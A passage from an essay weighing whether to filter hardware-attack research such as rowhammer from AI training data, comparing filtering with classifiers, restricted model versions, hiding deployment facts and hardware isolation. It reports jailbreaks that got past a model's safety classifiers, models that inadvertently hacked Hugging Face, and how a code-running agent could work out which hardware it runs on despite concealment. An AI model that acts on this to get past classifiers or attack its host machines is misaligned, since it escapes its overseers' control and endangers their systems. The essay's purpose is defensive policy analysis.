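| Radiation test report | How easily particles flip bits in named chips | Removes it | Keeps it |
| Emissions standard | Limits on radio emissions and how to measure them | Keeps it | Keeps it |
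| Paper proposing a rowhammer defence | Physics, measurements and often an attack on an older defence | Removes it | Unsure |
| Write-up of a working exploit | Background and complete attack instructions | Removes it | Removes it |

Datasheets are the clearest case of texts to keep, but a crude filter might remove them. DDR5 memory has a command that lets the processor make a chip refresh the rows next to a frequently accessed one. A datasheet that explains this command may use the same terms as rowhammer papers, and two matches would be enough for a word-list filter to flag it.

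The labellers disagree about the radiation report because they have different readers in mind. A satellite designer needs the report to choose parts. It is of little use to most attackers, who don't have a particle beam. But some laboratories use a laser instead of a beam, and a map of where a laser flips bits in a security chip would help someone attack the chip. The cautious labeller could reasonably keep reports on ordinary memory and remove those on security chips, but would then need a rule about the type of chip as well as the content.

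The defence paper is a harder case. Microsoft, for example, built a rowhammer defence called Sigries into the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 processor, the circuit that sends commands to the memory chips. Sigries normally counts how often busy rows open, but switches to repairing rows at random when there are too many to track. In *From Fleet to Lab*, Taneja and Qureshi (2026) found a weakness in a switch between these modes that its designers had considered safe. They estimate that an attack could cause a failure within about a second, compared with 13 years if the controller used random repairs all the time. Microsoft hasn't published all of Sigries' settings, so they had to infer some, and the figure for the real processor may differ.

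Taneja and Qureshi then propose a replacement meant to be safer and to need less storage. A labeller judging the paper by its purpose would keep it, but one judging it by how readers could use it would remove at least the analysis of Sigries. Removing only that analysis would make the rest harder to understand. One version of the new design repairs rows more often around a change of mode, and a model that hadn't seen the analysis would have little idea why.

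With a token filter, both labellers could keep the background in the exploit write-up and remove the attack, but they would disagree about whether to keep the measurements.

Written rules can reduce such disagreements. For a different purpose, Zhou and colleagues had two experts label 380 questions by how much each answer depended on a particular device's conditions. The experts agreed on 90.3 percent, and a third expert settled the rest. Labelling hardware texts for hazard is probably harder, because it also requires guessing how someone might misuse them.

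### How a small error rate can remove a field

Even if experts agreed perfectly, a classifier would make mistakes, and a low error rate can be misleading when the targets are rare. Suppose 20,000 documents in a corpus of 10 million are about hardware attacks. The classifier catches 95 percent of those documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest (its false-positive rate).

- Targets caught: 20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000
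- Targets missed: 20,000 − 19,000 = 1,000
- Innocent documents removed: 9,980,000 × 0.01 = 99,800

Only 16 percent of the removed documents are targets, even though 99 percent of the non-target documents are kept. The mistakes won't be spread evenly, because a classifier rarely confuses a soil chemistry paper with one on rowhammer. If 60,000 of the mistakes come from a related field of 300,000 documents, such as memory design and circuit testing, that field loses a fifth of its texts, while everything else loses 0.4 percent. An average over all of science would barely show the damage.

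Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, ran a classifier over FineWeb, a public web corpus of about 24.5 billion documents, to collect text for training a cybersecurity assistant. It flagged about 125 million documents, or 0.51 percent, as cybersecurity text. The paper elsewhere gives 0.77 percent, which doesn't match its own totals. Hardware attacks would be a small part of that text, although their share of a science corpus could be larger than their share of the web.

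On test documents, the classifier caught 90.2 percent of the security texts, and 93.8 percent of the documents it flagged were about security. The test was much easier than the task in the example, where matching that 93.8 percent would mean removing only about 1,300 non-target documents along with the 19,000 targets. The published accuracy of 97.3 percent implies that about a sixth of the test documents were about security, compared with one in 500 that are targets in the example. It also implies a false-positive rate of about 1.2 percent, slightly worse than in the example.

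That rate can't have applied to the web as a whole, because the classifier would then have flagged more than 1 percent of FineWeb even if none of it were about security. The rate was lower on the web probably because most pages are about subjects such as shopping or sport, which are easy to tell from security. A science corpus has many more documents that resemble the targets, so its false-positive rate would probably be higher. A developer would have to measure it separately for each neighbouring field.

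A second check could reduce the number of related documents lost. In the example, the first classifier flags 118,800 documents, few enough for a large language model to read in full. If the large model cleared 95 percent of the wrongly flagged documents and mistakenly cleared 5 percent of the targets, the related field would lose 3,000 documents, or 1 percent, instead of a fifth. The number of missed targets would rise from 1,000 to 1,950. However, when researchers at Anthropic tried a large model as a second check on texts about weapons, it made their filter worse, so a developer couldn't assume that such a check would help.

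### Which engineering tasks depend on the research

**Designing memory controllers** depends heavily on susceptibility content. The simplest defence against rowhammer is to repair the neighbours of a row with a fixed probability p each time the row opens. If a cell fails after N activations of the rows beside it, the chance that no repair comes in time is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

Taneja and Qureshi plan for chips that fail after 3,000 activations on each side, or 6,000 in all, and set p to 1/150. The chance of failure in any one attempt is then e^−40, or about 4 in a billion billion. A designer who knew only the 2014 threshold of about 140,000 activations would expect p = 1/3,500 to be equally safe. On a chip that failed at 6,000, the chance of failure would be e^−1.7, or 18 percent. Setting p very high to be safe would slow the memory down. They estimate that memory under constant activity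 loses 2.6 percent of its bandwidth at p = 1/200 and 5.2 percent at p = 1/100.

Rowhammer defence has also become an ordinary exercise in computer design. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 20 design tasks. One of the two memory tasks is to tune a rowhammer defence so that it slows the memory as little as possible at a fixed level of protection. Across all 20 tasks, all four agents matched or beat the reference designs on average when a simulator gave them repeated feedback. Without it, only GPT-5.5 did, and the others averaged between 45 and 72 percent of the reference performance. An agent that can't test its designs has to rely more on what it learned in training, so a filter would probably do most harm in early design work.

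**Choosing error correction** requires knowing how many bits are likely to flip together. A code that repairs single errors seems ample for natural faults (at most 20 per billion device-hours, as given in the section on learning without the texts), but not for rowhammer. If flips occurred independently, the number of blocks with two flips would grow with the square of the number of flips, so a hundredfold increase in flips would mean 10,000 times as many blocks that the code couldn't repair. An engineer needs rowhammer measurements to know that such increases happen, but not instructions for causing them.

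**Certifying equipment** requires knowledge of attacks for security certificates, but not for emissions tests or car safety tests. Zhou and colleagues list several security schemes for connected devices, including SESIP and PSA Certified, that require resistance to side channels and deliberate faults at some levels. They argue that to protect a device, a vendor needs "the same knowledge an attacker uses to break it". This fairly describes their own questions, many of which are about carrying out attacks or diagnosing why one failed.

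Their results suggest that models have little surplus competence in this area. The best of 11 models scored 83.6 percent overall. When the models had to judge whether a security claim was true and explain why, they gave the right verdict 88.5 percent of the time, but their explanations earned only 53.4 percent of the marks. They did best on fitting a security module into a larger device, the part of the test that draws least on research about physical attacks.

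Filtering would also make models worse at **building secure chips**, but two benchmarks suggest that a narrow filter's effect would be uneven. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on writing hardware designs and firmware from prompts that didn't mention security. Their first attempts passed 74 to 94 percent of the functional tests but only 28 to 43 percent of the security tests. A general reminder about security raised the scores of several leading models, and naming the type of flaw raised them further. The models therefore had relevant knowledge from training that they didn't use until prompted, and a filter could remove some of it.

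Most of the flaws in that benchmark are mistakes in a design's logic, such as a lock that one part of the chip ignores. Research on rowhammer or radio emissions has little to do with them, and a filter limited to the four bodies of research would leave in most of the relevant texts. The models did worst on flaws involving power, clocks, temperature and resets, and on those involving memory. These are the categories closest to fault injection and rowhammer, so the filter would most harm performance on the flaws that models already handle worst.

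An engineer might try to replace the missing knowledge by putting reference material in the prompt. *SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar. It planted 413 flaws in real open-source chip components and asked nine recent models to find, name and repair them. Access to a searchable database of hardware weaknesses made all nine models better at naming the flaws, but only five better at repairing them. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score, which rose from 52.4 to 59.8 out of 100 with the database, but the share of flaws it repaired fell from 75.3 to 70.9 percent.

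These models had presumably all been trained on a good deal of text about security, so a filtered model might gain more from the database. But the result is less encouraging than the one in biology, where filtered models given a summary in the prompt did almost as well as an unfiltered one. The biology task was easier, though, because the models had to answer questions about a summary rather than repair a chip.

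### The case that little would be lost

Supporters of filtering can reply that these examples mostly concern defence papers and measurements, which a careful developer would keep. Write-ups of working exploits are few and largely self-contained. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* found 32 papers on rowhammer attacks to review, far fewer than the papers on memory. If the four bodies together contained 2,000 exploit write-ups, an expert who spent ten minutes on each could label them in about 330 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work. The developer could then remove them by name, with almost no false positives.

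Much hardware engineering also doesn't involve attacks. In *Synthesizing Fast and Accurate Immediate-Response DRAM Latency Models with Agents* (2026), AI agents write programs that predict how long a memory request will take. The agents receive the chip's organisation and timings, the sizes of its queues and a simulator to test against. The task doesn't seem to require papers on rowhammer attacks.

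Knowledge of side channels would also have helped little with the much larger task in *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), where agents design circuits that run a language model. Across 9,136 attempts, four agents struggled mainly with values that the circuit stores from one step to the next. An error in a stored value can leave the current output correct but spoil a later one. Feedback that pointed to the first wrong value raised the share of accepted designs by 25 to 47 percentage points.

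Even a memory designer may not need a model trained on susceptibility figures. The formula for random repairs is simple probability, and a designer at a chip company can put the current threshold in the prompt. Ben-Moshe's distinction between writing safe code and attacking code would then also apply to much of hardware design.

This argument is convincing for attack code and device-specific instructions, but less so for analysis of why a defence failed, which is exploitation content that designers of the next defence need. Removing papers by name also leaves copies of their contents in theses, lecture notes, news articles and other papers. Removing those too would require a classifier, which would bring back the false positives. A narrow filter can therefore do little damage to the model's engineering knowledge, but probably only if the developer accepts that it will miss a good deal of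 exploit material.

Premise 4 looks mostly true for a filter aimed at exploitation passages, apart from some loss in secure chip design. It looks doubtful for a filter that also removes susceptibility content, and false for one that removes existence content, since that would mean removing basic electronics. These judgements are based on what the literature contains. Nobody seems to have trained a model without hardware-attack research and measured what it could no longer do.

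### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment would train several models on the same science and engineering corpus with different removals:

| What the developer removes | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The starting level |
| Exploitation passages | The cost of a narrow filter |
| Exploitation and susceptibility passages | Whether engineering tasks depend on the measurements |
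| Every document that a classifier flags | The extra cost of false positives |
| The same amount of text as in the previous row, chosen at random from computer engineering | Whether a loss comes from the missing subject or just from having less text |

The last row is an important control because a model trained without a fifth of the texts on memory design would probably be worse at memory design, whatever those texts covered.

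Each model would then take three groups of tests. Any trial of removal would need the first two, which are engineering tests and attack tests run on isolated machines. The third would cover the overlap between engineering and attacks, including the tasks most at risk, such as setting a repair probability, choosing an error-correcting code, reading a radiation report and tuning the defence in *ArchEval v0.5*. The researchers should run the overlap tests with and without reference documents in the prompt, because a loss of ability matters much less if a datasheet can make up for it.

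The tests would have to be large. *CESBench* has 51 questions on fault injection, and models averaged about 71 percent on them. If each answer were simply right or wrong, the uncertainty in the difference between two models would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 51) = 0.18

or 18 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a loss of 10 points. Getting the uncertainty down to 3 points would take almost 1,800 questions, or somewhat fewer if the researchers compared the models question by question.

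Model size is also a problem. The agents tested in *AIChipBench* are among the strongest available, but the best scored only about 25 out of 100. A small model trained for the experiment would almost certainly score zero, with or without a filter. The researchers could start with models of about 2 billion parameters and measure how well they predict engineering texts and answer short questions. At $4 an hour for a data-centre GPU, training one of these models on 20 tokens per parameter would cost about $2,000, so three runs of each of the five versions would cost around $30,000. Paying experts to label the passages might well cost more. Models of 7 billion parameters would cost about 12 times as much to train, and testing attack ability on real machines might require even larger models.

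If removing exploitation passages greatly reduced attack ability and left the overlap tests within a few points of the random-removal control, premise 4 would hold for a narrow filter, and a developer would have good reason to use one. If attack ability fell only when the susceptibility passages were also removed, and memory design scores fell too, the developer would have to choose between a safer model and one that is better at engineering. If engineering scores held up but attack ability hardly changed, because the models could work out the attacks from the remaining texts, the filter would do no harm but would not make the model safer, and premise 2 would have failed.

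## Other ways to limit the risk

Premise 5 is that no measure with smaller drawbacks protects as well as filtering. Filtering takes little computing, so its main drawbacks are the expert labelling it requires and whatever engineering competence the model loses. A developer has at least four alternatives, which differ in whether they address a person misusing the model or the model acting outside its task.

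### Refusals and classifiers

A developer can leave the papers in the corpus and try to stop the finished model from using them for harm. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier, which is a separate AI system, checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous.

Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On the same day, it gave a small group access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 therefore has the same knowledge of hacking as Mythos 5. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

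In tests where nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Just a week before the release, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. The outside tests are therefore probably better evidence than the company's confidence.

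The main drawback is that users lose useful answers. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, and sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. According to Silicon Canals, these included routine questions about mitochondria and cancer. An average over all sessions can look low even when one group is blocked constantly. If hardware engineers accounted for 2 percent of a science-only model's sessions, a classifier could interrupt all of their sessions and the overall rate would still be only 2 percent. But a developer can retrain a classifier in weeks, whereas restoring a missing subject requires training the model again.

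Classifiers fail when somebody finds a way around them. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

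The bypass seems to have been minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others could check it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

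Anthropic now proposes to score jailbreaks on four criteria, one of which is how far they take a user beyond existing tools. By that measure, a jailbreak would score low if it made a model explain the public GPUBreach code, and higher if it made the model adapt the attack to a card nobody had tested.

These measures protect only hosted models, which run on the company's own computers, where it can put a classifier between the model and the customer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifier and cheaply fine-tune away its refusals. Filtering the training data is harder to undo.

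Classifiers mostly address misuse, but they can also check an agent's actions, since Anthropic's classifiers examine the model's outputs as well as users' requests. However, a rowhammer program consists of ordinary reads from memory it is allowed to use, so a classifier trained mainly on software attacks might wrongly label it as a simulation or a memory test.

### Two versions of the model

A developer can also offer a limited model to the public and a fuller one to registered specialists. The best-known precedent is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 because it considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including NVIDIA and the chip company Broadcom, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. In June Anthropic added about 150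 more organisations, some in hardware.

In October the company replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models still block most cybersecurity work. OpenAI similarly limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers initially, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

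Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a thief who stole either would have everything. The developer of a science-only model could separate its two versions more thoroughly:

1. Pretrain a model on the filtered corpus.
2. Release that model to the public, after the usual fine-tuning.
3. Train a copy further on the removed texts.
4. Offer the copy only to memory designers, chip security engineers and other specialists who register.

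Step 3 would probably take little compute, given how quickly filtered models relearn. Localisation methods could produce both versions from one training run. The public version lacks the texts either way, so this is more a way to reduce the harm filtering does under premise 4 than an alternative to filtering.

However, somebody has to decide who counts as a specialist. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how selective access lets AI companies influence which defenders get the best tools. This could be a particular problem for hardware research, where university researchers have found many of the flaws that vendors missed. A program that admitted chip companies first would leave out the people most likely to show that those companies' defences don't work. Anthropic's current *Cyber Verification Program* is more open, since it is available to customers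 on any paid plan who pass its vetting.

People without permission can also gain access to a restricted model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group began using Mythos Preview in April 2026. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. It reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. Competitors also catch up, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

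Offering two versions of the model, one filtered and one fuller, helps against misuse but does little about a model acting outside its task. The specialists who need the fuller version are also the most likely to run it on susceptible hardware, because their job is to test such hardware.

### Withholding facts about the model's own machines

A much narrower filter would leave all general research in the training data and remove only facts about the model's own deployment, such as the types of machine that run the model and its agents, how the machines are connected, which driver versions they use and whether error correction is on. This filter would guard only against a model acting outside its task. It would not hinder a human attacker, who wants to get into somebody else's computer and doesn't need to know about the developer's machines.

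The model would lose very little competence, because these facts aren't in textbooks and nobody needs them to design a bridge or a memory chip. Most of the relevant documents belong to the developer, whose staff could remove them by name instead of relying on a classifier that also catches harmless papers. The main exception is an agent that writes fast code for graphics cards, because it has to know something about the card.

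Hardware attacks depend heavily on the target, so an agent that doesn't know whether its card is an A6000 or a newer model with no known bit flips can't tell whether rowhammer is worth trying.

It may be able to find out, though. If eight types of card are equally likely, the filter hides

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

of information, and three yes-or-no observations that each halve the list would recover it. An agent that can run commands often needs only one, because operating systems report what hardware they are running on. A developer can hide those reports behind a virtual machine, but the agents in *ProcReverser* worked out most of the settings that researchers had hidden from them.

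A model that can't run code has to guess what hardware it runs on. Its training data shows roughly when the developer trained it, which narrows down the chip generation, and news articles may mention what the developer has bought. The people who reached Mythos Preview guessed its location in a similar way, and a model trained on documents about its developer's habits might make similar guesses.

The filter therefore has few drawbacks but gives weak protection. It stays effective longest in a model that can't run code, but such a model is also the least able to carry out a hardware attack. If the model is an agent, the filter might delay an attack by the time the agent takes to identify the machine.

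### Fixing the hardware and limiting access

A developer can instead make the attacks fail, mostly with standard security engineering:

- Run agents' programs on cards with no known bit flips. If that isn't possible, turn on both error correction and the IOMMU, which limits what a card can reach in the host's memory.
- Log memory errors and stop any job that causes an unusual number of them.
- Install vendors' fixes, and clear GPU memory before another user's program can run.
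- Give each agent a machine that holds no secrets, shares no card with other customers and has only the network connections its task requires.

These measures work equally well whether the model read about an attack, derived it from a textbook or found it by accident while searching for a faster program. They therefore avoid the main weakness of filtering under premise 2. They also protect against human attackers, so a careful developer would want most of them anyway.

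The costs are moderate. Error correction slows machine learning programs, so an owner would need 103 to 111 cards to do the work of 100. Replacing susceptible cards or giving each agent its own machine costs more.

Hardware fixes don't protect against flaws that nobody knows about yet, as GPUThor showed owners who relied on error correction. Isolation also depends on people noticing trouble in time. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. The incident shows that models can break into other people's systems without anyone intending it, though it doesn't show that a model would attack hardware.

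A developer can fix only its own machines, so protecting other machines from misuse depends on their owners. Experience with software suggests that this will be slow. By June 2026, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a wider program to help defenders and wrote that cyber risk still hadn't fallen enough. Hardware fixes are likely to take longer because owners have to replace vulnerable memory instead of updating it.

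### Whether filtering adds anything

The table compares how the measures hold up in two situations that defeat many safeguards.

| Measure | Someone obtains the weights | The model can work out the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering exploitation passages | Helps until they fine-tune the model | Fails |
| Refusals and classifiers | Fail | May still block the request or the output |
| Two versions, with the public one filtered | Same as filtering, unless they obtain the fuller version | Fails |
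| Withholding deployment facts | No help to other people's machines | Helps until an agent identifies its machine |
| Hardware fixes and isolation | Protect machines whose owners have installed them | Still work against known flaws |

Premise 5 looks false for a hosted model that only answers questions. Classifiers protect against misuse reasonably well there, they are easier to correct than a training-data filter, and the model can't attack its own hardware without a person's help. If the weights are public, filtering works better than the developer's other options, but it helps little when the attacker can read the same papers and use other models.

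For an isolated agent that runs code, hardware fixes and isolation protect better than a filter because they don't depend on what the model knows. But they don't protect against flaws that nobody has found or that owners can't fix. A filter that removes only passages on exploitation could make such flaws harder for the agent to use, with little harm to its engineering ability. The premise is too strong as stated, but it is plausible in this case that filtering adds some protection to the other measures. Nobody has measured how much it adds.

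### New findings and old ones

The proposed filter covers only research that is already public. In late 2026, AI companies and the US government had to decide what to do with attacks that were not public.

They had been fairly open until then. In July, Anthropic published its models' attacks on HAWK and a weakened form of AES. The attacks did not affect any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was almost ideal. The world is replacing older public-key methods with post-quantum ones, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, so attacks found now can still influence which post-quantum methods people adopt.

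On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

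*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly called for faster upgrades on December 2, and that eight large technology companies supported the call. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the two AI companies had confirmed or denied this by December 4, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

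VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people can trust a cipher only after many experts have tried to break it. Delaying publication of a dangerous result gives users of the affected system time to respond, but stopping the research leaves the weakness for somebody else to find. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within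 one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the field, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Part of the argument also applies to hardware, since the weak memory cells would still be there if researchers stopped looking for rowhammer. Filtering leaves the papers public, so it doesn't restrict disclosure, but it makes one model less useful for discovering new flaws. Goldwasser considers restricting discovery worse than restricting disclosure. The effect is small while researchers have other tools, and giving specialists a version trained on more of this research would reduce it further.

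Keeping a new attack secret limits misuse by withholding something attackers can't look up, whereas filtering old results removes only one of many ways to reach a public paper. Secrecy also has a greater downside, because outside experts can't check the result or build on it. Publishing an attack can't be undone, but a developer who regrets a filter can train on the missing papers later.

A time limit is easier to set for secrecy than for a filter. The companies can publish their cryptographic findings once most systems have moved to the new standards, much as researchers publish after coordinated disclosure. A filter on rowhammer research has no such end date, because it stays useful until the susceptible cards go out of service.

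Most of these differences disappear for an agent in a closed sandbox. It can't reach an unpublished result or a paper that its developer removed from the training data, and in both cases the protection lasts until the agent works out the attack or somebody gives it the text. New results are also the easiest material to filter. A company that trains models on its internal documents could include its secret findings by accident, but it should know where every copy is, and it could remove them without removing any textbook knowledge.
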